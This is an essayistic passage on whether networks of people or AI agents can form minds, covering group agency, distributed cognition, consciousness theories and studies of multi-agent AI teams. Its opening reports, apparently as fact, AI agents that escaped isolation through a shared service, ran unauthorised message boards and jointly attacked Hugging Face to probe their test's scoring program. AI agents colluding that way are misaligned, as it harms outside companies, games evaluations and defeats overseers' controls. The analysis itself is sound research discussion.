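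The incident also reveals a weakness in the plan for sandbox economies. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but a service they all used let them communicate. They then invented some of the methods that make interactions between agents more reliable, such as verified identities and rules for shared property. These methods help agents cooperate on any task, including attacking a company, so someone outside the group has to monitor how the agents use them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may deliberately adopt such collectives.

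### Did the group have a goal of its own?

The agents that formed the collective may already have learned to work together. OpenAI says it keeps most agents isolated during training and testing, but in some cases lets them delegate work to each other and communicate. One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. The investigators couldn't look into this because they and OpenAI had agreed on a narrower set of questions.

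OpenAI's agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 6 July, after investigating an outage that agents had caused, the company moved to a fresh copy of the service the agents had been using, which erased their earlier messages. The agents had a new board running about two days later. If boards had helped agents score well in training, the training would have strengthened their habit of looking for boards, but nobody has shown that this happened.

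The message boards and the cooperation are poor examples of weak emergence, which has to be unexpected. By July OpenAI had reason to expect the boards, and cooperation is unsurprising in models that have been rewarded for it. The division of labour and the choice of Hugging Face as a target are much better examples, because they developed through the agents' messages without anyone planning them. When one agent found a way in and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined.

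The goal itself was less novel. Nearly all the agents in the table were trying to learn about the scoring program because OpenAI had given each of them a test to pass. The group pursued this aim on a scale that no single agent could have managed, much as groups in the naming games magnified a slight preference for the letter M. Some agents' willingness to give up their own chances in order to help the others comes closest to showing a goal that belonged to the group. Researchers could check whether interaction produced that willingness by giving the same test to a version of the model that had never been trained to work with other agents.

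This was also not a megasystem in Schneider's sense, because OpenAI owned all the agents and nearly all were copies of one model. That is worrying in one way, since OpenAI should have been able to control them much more easily than anyone could control a network with many owners. But the copies were also unusually well suited to working together. They had similar tasks, and they often understood messages so terse that outsiders could barely follow them, possibly because they thought alike. Agents from rival companies may find it harder to conspire. For now, the evidence of danger is stronger for many copies of one system than for the mixed networks that Schneider fears.

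## Can a network of minds be a mind?

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chances of passing the test to help the rest. We might say that the group wanted something, or suspect that this is only shorthand for what its members wanted. The same doubt arises about networks of people. Agency, cognition and consciousness need separate arguments. We easily assume that they go together because human minds pursue aims, work things out and have experiences, but a company may have aims without feeling anything, and a team can solve a problem without becoming a new person.

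### A court that disagrees with its judges

A group agent is a group that forms and acts on beliefs and aims attributable to the group itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of the view that such groups exist. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) begins with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he owed the victim a duty of care.

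| Judge | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the court follows the majority on the verdict, it finds the man not liable after finding that every condition for liability is met. If it derives the verdict from its findings, it holds him liable although two of its three judges think he isn't. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can't guarantee both that it follows its majority on every question and that its views are consistent.

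The problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose each person independently has a 60 percent chance of accepting each premise, and so a 36 percent chance of accepting both. With three judges, the votes clash in this way about 12 percent of the time. With a million voters, a clash is almost certain, because about 60 percent will accept each premise but only about 36 percent will accept the conclusion.

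Judges sometimes put the court's consistency ahead of their own views. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), Justice Anthony Kennedy of the US Supreme Court thought that a prisoner's confession had not been coerced, but five of his colleagues thought it had. Kennedy accepted their finding for the purposes of the case and agreed that using the confession had not been harmless, which gave the prisoner a new trial.

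In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. Each would support this only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has a majority of two to one. If the chairman takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company decides to make a sacrifice that none of its members wanted.

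Pettit thinks any group with a purpose will face such choices, because it builds up a record. A political party may promise in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it then votes in September on other spending without regard to those promises, it may promise to increase that too, and be ridiculed for making inconsistent promises. To be taken seriously, the party has to let its earlier decisions limit its later ones. Its views will then sometimes differ from those of its members, and we can hold the party to its views. Pettit thinks this is enough to make the party an agent, and even a person of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". He doesn't think it is conscious, or that it exists apart from what its members think and do.

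One objection is that members may be steering the group. If judge A knows that the court will derive its verdict from the premises, he can pretend to doubt that the defendant caused the harm. The majority on that question disappears and the defendant goes free, as A wanted. Someone who treated the court as a single mind would think the evidence had failed to convince it, and would miss A's manipulation. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* raises an empirical objection. It tested the dilemma and found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, only a difference in the rationality people expect from individuals and from majority voting. It concludes that the dilemma concerns the design of institutions, not the existence of group minds.

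These objections are strongest against the idea that a group's decisions don't depend on its members, which Pettit also rejects, but they don't solve the puzzle about the workers. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Tomasello's account of joint action, which starts from a goal that partners share. But none of the workers has the goal of giving up the pay rise until the procedure produces that goal. It seems reasonable to call giving up the pay rise the company's decision, as long as we remember that the phrase implies little.

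### Who speaks for the internet?

A group needs a way to reach joint judgments before it can be an agent. As *Collective Wisdom* points out, an expert panel has one, unlike a random crowd of pedestrians. Pettit similarly contrasts a political party with the public. An opinion poll may find that the public wants lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else. Nobody can reproach the public for this, since each person polled may hold consistent views and the public as a group never committed to being consistent.

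The internet as a whole is in the same position as the public. In 2010 *The Lancet* withdrew a paper that had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A journal can do this because it has editors who answer for what it publishes. Some websites still repeat the claim, and nobody can withdraw it on behalf of the whole internet. Search engines don't solve this problem, because they rank pages without requiring them to agree.

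The network contains group agents, although it is not one itself. If two Wikipedia articles give different dates for the same battle, a reader can point this out and the editors will usually settle on one. Heylighen recalls a suggestion by Robert Muller, a former Assistant Secretary-General of the United Nations, that the UN and its associated organisations form part of the Earth's brain. The UN has a charter and voting procedures, and people can accuse it of breaking its word, so it may well be a group agent. But its members are states, and it has no power to reconcile what billions of people write online.

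The agents at OpenAI came somewhat closer, since they shared a purpose and a message board and could veto each other's plans. But a veto only stops an action, and the group had no procedure for testing its beliefs. It kept its mistaken idea about the scoring program for days.

A network can be dangerous without meeting Pettit's standard. Schneider says the autonomous global brain she fears need not have free will, or beliefs and desires as philosophers understand them. Evidence of such a network would be a good reason to worry about it, but would not show that it has a mind.

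### The ship's position and Otto's notebook

It is easier to show that a group can think than that it can want something. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy ship worked out their position near the coast. Two of them, on opposite sides of the ship, measured the direction of landmarks and reported the figures by telephone. A third logged them, and a fourth drew a line on the chart for each landmark. The ship was where the lines crossed. Three lines seldom meet exactly, so they usually formed a small triangle, and a large triangle meant somebody had made a mistake.

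None of the sailors did the whole calculation. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, because the steps a lone navigator might do in his head took place among several people and their instruments. On one voyage the ship lost power and its main compass failed, so the team had to correct every measurement by adding several numbers. They did this inconsistently at first, but after a few dozen measurements they had settled into an efficient division of labour that none of them had planned.

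Weather forecasting does something similar for the whole planet. Ships, balloons, satellites and weather stations send measurements to a few forecasting centres, whose computers combine them into a picture of the atmosphere that no observer could form alone. So distributed cognition already exists on a global scale. But these systems work because people agreed on what to measure, in what units and how to check it, and most of the internet has no check equivalent to the triangle on the chart.

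The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered whether an individual's mind, rather than a group's, can extend beyond the body. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), they describe a woman called Inga who wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

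If they are right, everyone with a smartphone might have a mind that reaches into the network. Schneider leaves the debate open, but doubts that using a laptop is enough. She reports the objection by the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa that information from a notebook has to enter through the senses, and is much less integrated with the brain than the brain's own parts are. She is more confident about implants. In an example of Clark's, a woman called Diva loses the ability to do division after brain damage, and a chip in her brain restores it. Schneider agrees that the chip would be part of Diva's thinking, and adds that it could do the same job from outside her body over a wireless link.

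She doesn't need extended minds for her main argument about the global brain, since people can exchange information with a system without their minds extending into it. Extended minds also wouldn't show that the network has a mind. Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, and if two people kept a notebook together, it might be part of both their minds. If everybody's mind extended into the web, there would be some eight billion overlapping minds rather than a single mind.

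The comparison with Otto also depends on trust. He wrote the notebook himself, whereas other people write most of what we find online, and companies decide what we see first. If a stranger could rewrite Otto's notebook overnight, we might doubt whether it was part of his mind, or think the stranger had gained frightening power over his mind.

### Would it feel like anything?

Schneider prefers to speak of extended cognition because many philosophers who think cognition can extend beyond the skull don't say the same of consciousness. She doesn't claim that the global brain is conscious, and recommends waiting to see whether AI can be conscious.

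Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes us cry out and try to get away. In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block challenged this view by imagining a billion people in China who each do the work of one neuron. They signal to one another by two-way radio according to simple rules, and together they control an artificial body as a brain would. If functionalism is true and they copy the right causal roles, the whole system should be able to feel pain when the body hits its thumb with a hammer, which Block finds very hard to believe.

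Functionalists reply that it is just as hard to believe that a lump of wet cells can feel pain, and we know that one can. This is a fair answer, because our intuitions about strange systems may only reflect what we are used to. But it gives little support to the idea that the global brain is a mind, because the people in Block's thought experiment copy a brain signal by signal, and nobody has shown that the pattern of messages on the internet resembles that of a brain in any detail.

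The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't need such a detailed copy. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who hold that minds are entirely physical. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, since rabbits are biologically so much like us.
2. They should also accept consciousness in aliens that behave like us, even if the aliens' bodies are very different. Denying it would be mere prejudice in favour of Earth.
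3. Some of these aliens might have scattered parts. One of his examples is a creature whose head contains millions of insects instead of neurons, and another has limbs that can detach and go on thinking together by exchanging signals.
4. So materialists can't deny that the United States is conscious merely because its parts are separate people.
5. The United States also does the kinds of things that lead materialists to call rabbits and aliens conscious. It monitors itself, pursues goals and responds to threats, and it describes and criticises itself in official reports.

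In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), a post announcing the argument, Schwitzgebel left open whether to accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without accepting the conclusion, or become sceptical of this way of doing metaphysics.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher François Kammerer suggested that a group is not conscious if it acts like a conscious being only because its conscious members have ideas about the group. The United States protests at an insult because its diplomats think their country has been insulted, whereas neurons have no ideas about the brain they belong to. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel replies that this rule looks ad hoc, may not exclude every existing group, and makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its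 members.

The global brain is a good example of his second worry. In Heylighen's learning web, people strengthen links just by following them, without thinking about the web as a whole, so Kammerer's rule might not exclude it. But Schwitzgebel's argument relies on features such as the United States' borders, government and official spokesmen. The internet lacks these, so his argument supports the idea of a conscious country better than that of a conscious internet.

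Integrated information theory rules out nested minds. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed it, identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly how much the interacting parts of a system do as a whole beyond what they would do separately. This quantity is called phi. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

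Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ann and Bob each have a phi of 10, and that they form a system with a phi of 1 when they talk. Ann and Bob are conscious, but the pair is not. If surgeons joined their brains with more and more nerve fibres, the pair's phi might rise to 12. One new mind would then replace their two separate ones. On this theory, Teilhard's union of humanity could produce a single consciousness only if each person's separate consciousness ceased to exist.

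Present networks are nowhere near this, since the links within a brain are vastly richer than those between people. Tononi and his colleagues also think that ordinary digital computers have almost no integrated information, whatever software they run. But the theory is a weak basis for ruling out a conscious network. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Others thought this unfair, but few would regard the exclusion rule as established.

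### How a society differs from a brain

If no theory of consciousness can settle the matter, a lot depends on how closely society resembles a brain. The main difference, which Spencer noticed in the nineteenth century, is that one part of an animal's body specialises in feeling while the others become insensitive, but in a society consciousness is "diffused throughout the aggregate". When a city goes hungry, only its citizens feel the hunger. Spencer concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members, not the other way round.

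Heylighen's objection to arguments based only on the number of parts holds even within the brain. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one are conscious. How the parts are organised seems to matter far more than how many there are.

People also differ from neurons in having interests of their own. A neuron gains nothing by sending a false signal, since it shares its genes with the rest of the body and has no life outside it, whereas someone who sells fake medicine gains a good deal by lying about it. People in a network therefore have to put much of their effort into deciding whom to believe, which a brain need not do with its own cells. This doesn't make a collective mind impossible, because courts and companies can act despite their members' rivalries. But they rely on rules and supervision to do so, and we can't assume that a network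 without these would do as well.

Brains also owe their organisation to natural selection, which eliminated animals whose brains worked badly. John Stewart, the evolutionist who told the story of the warlord, accepts that this can't happen to the planet because, in a line Ronfeldt quotes, "there is no population of competing superorganisms" at the global level. Stewart concludes that humanity would have to build a global superorganism on purpose. Selection can still improve the websites and companies within the network, and a single brain learns without competing against others. So the lack of rivals doesn't rule out a global mind, but it removes the main reason to expect one to arise by itself.

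Heylighen points out that organisms are decentralised, which is a good answer to the fear that comparing society with an organism suits dictators. Even Ronfeldt, who rejects the model, accepts that dictators who used it relied on outdated biology. But a ruler could still ask people to suffer for the good of the whole, and that demand would be much harder to resist if the whole had feelings. Pettit's group agents pose less of a threat, since they feel nothing, and he holds that individuals always decide for themselves whether to act for the group.

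### How to tell a mind from a market

Consistency isn't enough to distinguish a mind from a market. Suppose a euro buys 1.10 dollars, a dollar buys 150 yen, and a euro buys 170 yen. Anyone can change a euro into 170 yen and then into about 1.13 dollars, three cents more than the euro buys directly. Traders will do so until the three rates agree. They remove the contradiction as reliably as Pettit's party does, but only because each of them wants to make a profit.

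It is easier to tell whether a group has its own aim when its members' wants change. If smokers lose interest in cigarettes, the market sells fewer. But tobacco companies responded to falling demand by launching new advertising and products and entering new countries, as an agent does when something blocks its aim. If a global network kept producing the same result in different ways, although no person, company or AI system within it was trying to, that would be evidence that the network had an aim. The internet's ability to send data around a broken cable doesn't count, because engineers designed it to do that.

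Researchers could test whether a network thinks by correcting an error in one part and seeing whether other parts revise whatever depended on it. In the navigation team, one corrected bearing changed the ship's position on the chart within minutes. On the web, corrections often reach far fewer people than the original mistakes.

The neuroscientist Marcello Massimini and his colleagues developed a test for consciousness in people. It sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the electrical response, which is high when people are awake or dreaming and much lower in dreamless sleep. The researchers could check their measure because people wake up and describe their dreams. Nobody knows of a comparable test for networks. Someone could release a striking piece of news on the internet and similarly measure the complexity of the reaction, but the result would mean very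 little without another network already known to be conscious or not.

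## Does connecting minds make them more intelligent?

Researchers test whether groups are more intelligent than individuals by giving both the same problem and comparing the results. They have done this with people for decades and have recently begun to do it with large numbers of AI agents. Sometimes the group does much better, and sometimes it does worse than its best member would have done alone, partly for mathematical reasons.

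### What a vote can add

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. Suppose three judges each have a 60 percent chance of reaching the right verdict, and none influences the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. So the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 judges, it is right about 75 percent of the time, and with 101, about 98 percent. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of three is then right 35.2 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent.

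Now suppose one judge is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent. The majority is right 79.2 percent of the time, which is better than the judges' average of 70 percent but worse than the best judge alone.

Condorcet's result also requires the judges to make their mistakes independently. Suppose several people estimate the weight of an ox, with no general tendency to guess too high or too low. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If a single estimate has variance σ², the average of *n* estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the group is really worth:

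*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Number of estimates | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.3, averaging any number of them is at most as accurate as averaging about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent estimates. Increasing the group from ten people to ten thousand adds the equivalent of less than one independent estimate.

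Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. We can't put the 60 percent into the formula, because it isn't a correlation between numerical errors. But it suggests that a second opinion from a rival company's model is less useful than it seems.

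The formula applies only to groups that average their answers. A group that can check its answers may need only one member to be right. If each agent has a 2 percent chance of solving a puzzle and anyone can recognise a correct solution, a hundred agents working independently have an 87 percent chance of solving it. So when a large group of agents solves a hard problem, we can't conclude that they helped each other.

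### Are some groups generally clever?

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain by a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups, using 699 people working in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, forty groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over scarce resources, then played draughts against a computer.

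Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in performance between groups. This factor was a better predictor of how well a group played draughts than its members' individual intelligence was. Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking. Talkative people may not be the cause of the lower scores, since most members of a weak group may have little to say.

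Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson challenged the finding in 2017 after reanalysing published data. They argued that the general factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups that made no effort would do badly on every task, which could look like a general factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skills did. This is much more evidence than the original study had, though some of the same people collected it.

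Even if the factor is real, it measures how groups compare with other groups. These studies therefore help to explain why some committees perform better than others, but they don't show whether any committee performs better than its most capable member working alone.

### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) argued that a varied team can beat a team of the best individuals. In their computer model, 2,000 positions form a ring, and each has a random value of up to 100. A problem solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checks the positions that many places ahead and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value, and in a team, the next solver starts from there.

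Teams of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while teams of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved more generally that a large enough random team from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best performers, provided that every solver sometimes gets stuck and that, wherever one does, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.

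The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes nearly everything it claims to prove. A large random team will almost certainly include someone who can improve the answer whenever the others get stuck, so it always reaches the best one. As the pool of solvers grows, the best performers become near copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. These assumptions already imply that the random team does better. The theorem also assumes that every solver can recognize a better solution. Most people can't do that with bridge designs, so the theorem gives us no reason to let randomly chosen people design a bridge.

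Thompson is right that the theorem proves little, but the kind of team she finds so artificial now exists. A company that runs a thousand copies of its best language model has such a team, and adding more copies won't help where all of them get stuck. The copies do vary somewhat, because their output is partly random and they may have seen different files, but how much this helps depends on the task.

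### When people see one another's guesses

People in a network usually hear each other's opinions before they have settled on their own. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) studied how this affects their estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students answered each question five times. Depending on the question, they saw none of the others' answers, only the average, or every answer.

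When the students could see other answers, their own moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's average hardly became more accurate. Anyone who saw only the final answers would have found twelve people in close and confident agreement, and might easily have concluded that they knew the answer.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that influence can also help. They asked 1,360 people, mostly in networks of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. People then revised their estimates twice after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to. The group's average became more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections, but when one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's guess, whether or not it was accurate.

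The average improved because people with more accurate guesses tended to change them less. Suppose four friends guess how many sweets are in a jar that contains 100. If they see the group's average, Ruth and Sam move a tenth of the way towards it, while Tom and Vera, who are less sure, move halfway. If they see only Vera's guess, the other three move halfway towards it.

| Person | First guess | After seeing the average | After seeing only Vera's guess |
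|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 95 | 145 |
| Sam | 110 | 113 | 155 |
| Tom | 160 | 150 | 180 |
| Vera | 200 | 170 | 200 |
| Average | 140 | 132 | 170 |

If all four had moved the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average would have stayed at 140. It improved only because Ruth and Sam moved a smaller fraction than the other two. On a trick question, where the people who are wrong feel surest, the same process would make the group's answer worse.

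This fits Heylighen's hope for a network without a centre better than it fits the real internet, where a few accounts have millions of followers and most have almost none. It also doesn't mean that groups should discuss everything for as long as possible. In Zollman's model, doctors who shared all their results could abandon a better treatment too early. Here too, the guesses become more alike with every round, leaving less to learn from them.

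### Two million agents and hardly a reply

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with over two million members that post, comment and vote. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether anything like collective intelligence had emerged there. Their strict definition requires the group to beat its best member. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted three kinds of task and waited for replies.

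The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. Two models that often power Moltbook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0 and 15.7 percent of these correctly on their own. Moltbook's discussions reached the right answer 0.14 percent of the time, mainly because only 35 of the questions received any comments. Of those 35, the discussions got three right and the two models got five and seven, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

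Another task split an easy calculation across several comments. One post asked how many points a basketball player called Ara had scored in four years. Other test accounts then commented that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no comment from an ordinary member. But when agents did try to answer, they were right 11 times out of 12. The simplest task was to continue a count by posting the next number. Thirty-five of the 50 counting posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies to the others continued the count correctly.

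Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence. Their results support this well and count against Mayer-Kress and Barczys's idea that a system jumps to a new level once it has enough parts. The results are much weaker evidence about what these agents could achieve by working together, because the agents hardly interacted and nobody had given them a reason to answer. A stranger who posted a difficult chemistry problem on a human social network might get no reply either. Programmers do answer strangers on Stack Overflow, a website people visit for that purpose, where good answers raise their public score.

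Training can also change how agents respond to each other's messages. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to work through problems alone, and that messages from others interrupted them. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models to work together, which may be one reason the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated while those on Moltbook mostly ignored each other.

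### A village that outlasted its builders

Agents can build on each other's work without having a conversation. Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT studied this in SwarmWorld, a simulated world where language-model agents gather materials, build devices and write programs to control them. The simulator, rather than the agents, determines whether a device works (Envisioning, *SwarmWorld*, 2026).

Soha, a Vietnamese news site, describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers put 200 agents on a map of 72 by 54 squares with supplies of chitin, cellulose, fungi, minerals and seaweed, and asked them to make the environment better able to withstand drought, pollution and storms. Nobody gave them roles. The researchers compared four arrangements:

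1. Agents shared a world and could talk, teach, trade and edit each other's programs.
2. Agents shared a world and could not communicate, but could inspect devices and copy their programs.
3. Agents shared a world but could neither communicate nor copy programs, and saw only physical changes such as a new machine or a shrinking supply.
4. A hundred agents each worked in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

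When agents could copy, they developed designs from one device to the next. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to see which worked better.

At the end, the researchers removed all the agents and let disasters strike the devices left behind. Agents in the third arrangement, who shared a world but could neither talk nor copy, scored an average of 0.0446 for how well their devices kept working. That was about 25 percent better than the best isolated agent, which scored 0.0356. The gain can't have come from conversation, but it may have come from agents seeing what was already there and adding something different. Part of it may also be due to the number of builders, since each isolated agent had to equip a whole world alone.

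The isolated agents did nearly as well, or better, when the aim was one outstanding device. The paper therefore claims only "a bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026). This makes sense because a hundred separate attempts are a good way to find one brilliant design, whereas a village needs devices that work well together.

Shared records help a group only if its members use them. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes TerraLingua, an experiment in which agents could leave written records. Information lasted only when later agents read and reworked these records. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, agents write guides for newcomers but don't tell them where to find the guides, and agents later relearn the same lessons. Wikipedia avoids this partly because readers find articles through search engines, so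 no one has to remember that an article exists.

### One agent or many at the same cost

A team of ten agents usually does ten times as much computing as one agent, so it ought to do better even if its members don't help each other. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose correcting for this by dividing the team's performance by the best result a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. They call this ratio the collaboration gain (Γ). Working together has helped only if Γ is greater than 1, because otherwise a single agent with the same resources could do at least as well. They argue for the measure but don't report results of using it.

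*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), by researchers from Google, MIT and elsewhere, compared single agents with several kinds of team while keeping the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, about equal. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Agents that have to explain a half-finished plan to one another have fewer tokens left for finishing it.

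Coordination can take a surprising amount of effort. When developers asked 50 agents to build a civilisation in the game *Minecraft*, four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal, as Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports. The colony never thrived. This is only an anecdote, but human committees often have the same problem.

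More recent results are better for teams, though it is often unclear whether a team is more capable or just faster. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. However, Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher on some tests than single agents with plenty of time and resources. One task was finished only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

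Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, studied how the members of a successful team of AI agents helped each other. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 5.5, worked on the fractional Chern insulator, a state of electrons that survives only at very low temperatures because the energy gap protecting it is small. They searched for theoretical models with a larger gap, and a separate program tested every proposal. The agents had no assigned roles, and they shared ideas on a message board.

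The best teams enlarged the gap by a factor of 10.8 from one starting model and 16.3 from another. Six agents working alone enlarged it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2 from the first model. Starting from the second model, three of the six found nothing that passed the tests, and the others reached factors of 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5.

The researchers traced how a team of 18 agents improved the first model. One agent found a gain of 1.3 by adjusting amplitudes, which set the strength of a wave pattern. Another raised the gain to 2.4 by also making some phase adjustments, which shift the pattern. A third combined useful adjustments that six agents had found and reached 10.56 in several steps. Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together. Agents in the team did this in 45 percent of their requests, compared with less than 1 percent for isolated agents.

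Zhang and colleagues point out that each agent in the team used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, and conclude that the team's advantage didn't come from a larger budget. But the team had 18 agents, so if each used half as many tokens as an isolated agent, the team would still use nine times as many in total. The team's size may also explain why it tried a greater variety of search strategies. In the first two hours it tried 38, or about two per agent, while two isolated agents tried six between them, or three each. The combining of amplitude and phase is better evidence, because it was measured as a percentage, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of agents. It suggests that the agents did learn from each other, but we can't yet say how much this helped compared with the extra computing.

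### Ten thousand agents and a famous problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof gives an example of such a breakdown. According to The Brighter Side News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force drives it into a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up.

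The agents worked for about 88 hours, in groups that could communicate, and sent 2.7 million messages. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reports that OpenAI then spent another 17 hours translating the 165-page proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. This is a serious check, but it can only confirm that the steps prove the formal statement given to the computer. Mathematicians must still confirm that this statement matches the problem the institute set.

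Nobody had independently verified the proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* in the week of the announcement. The Clay Institute requires a solution to remain published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't officially recognise this one before late 2028. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

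Even if the proof is correct, it is weak evidence for collective intelligence. Brown gives most of the credit to the model and says he "wouldn't even attribute 10%" to having many agents. He also has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI didn't test this because such large runs are expensive.

Using many agents saved time. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent running for about a hundred years. But some of that work is wasted, because agents repeat what others have done or wait for each other. Economists model this by assuming that *N* workers make progress *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if no work is wasted. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. At those values,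 10,000 agents would be between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one. They would finish in days what would otherwise take months or years, but use at least 16 times as much computing.

### Separating collaboration from computation

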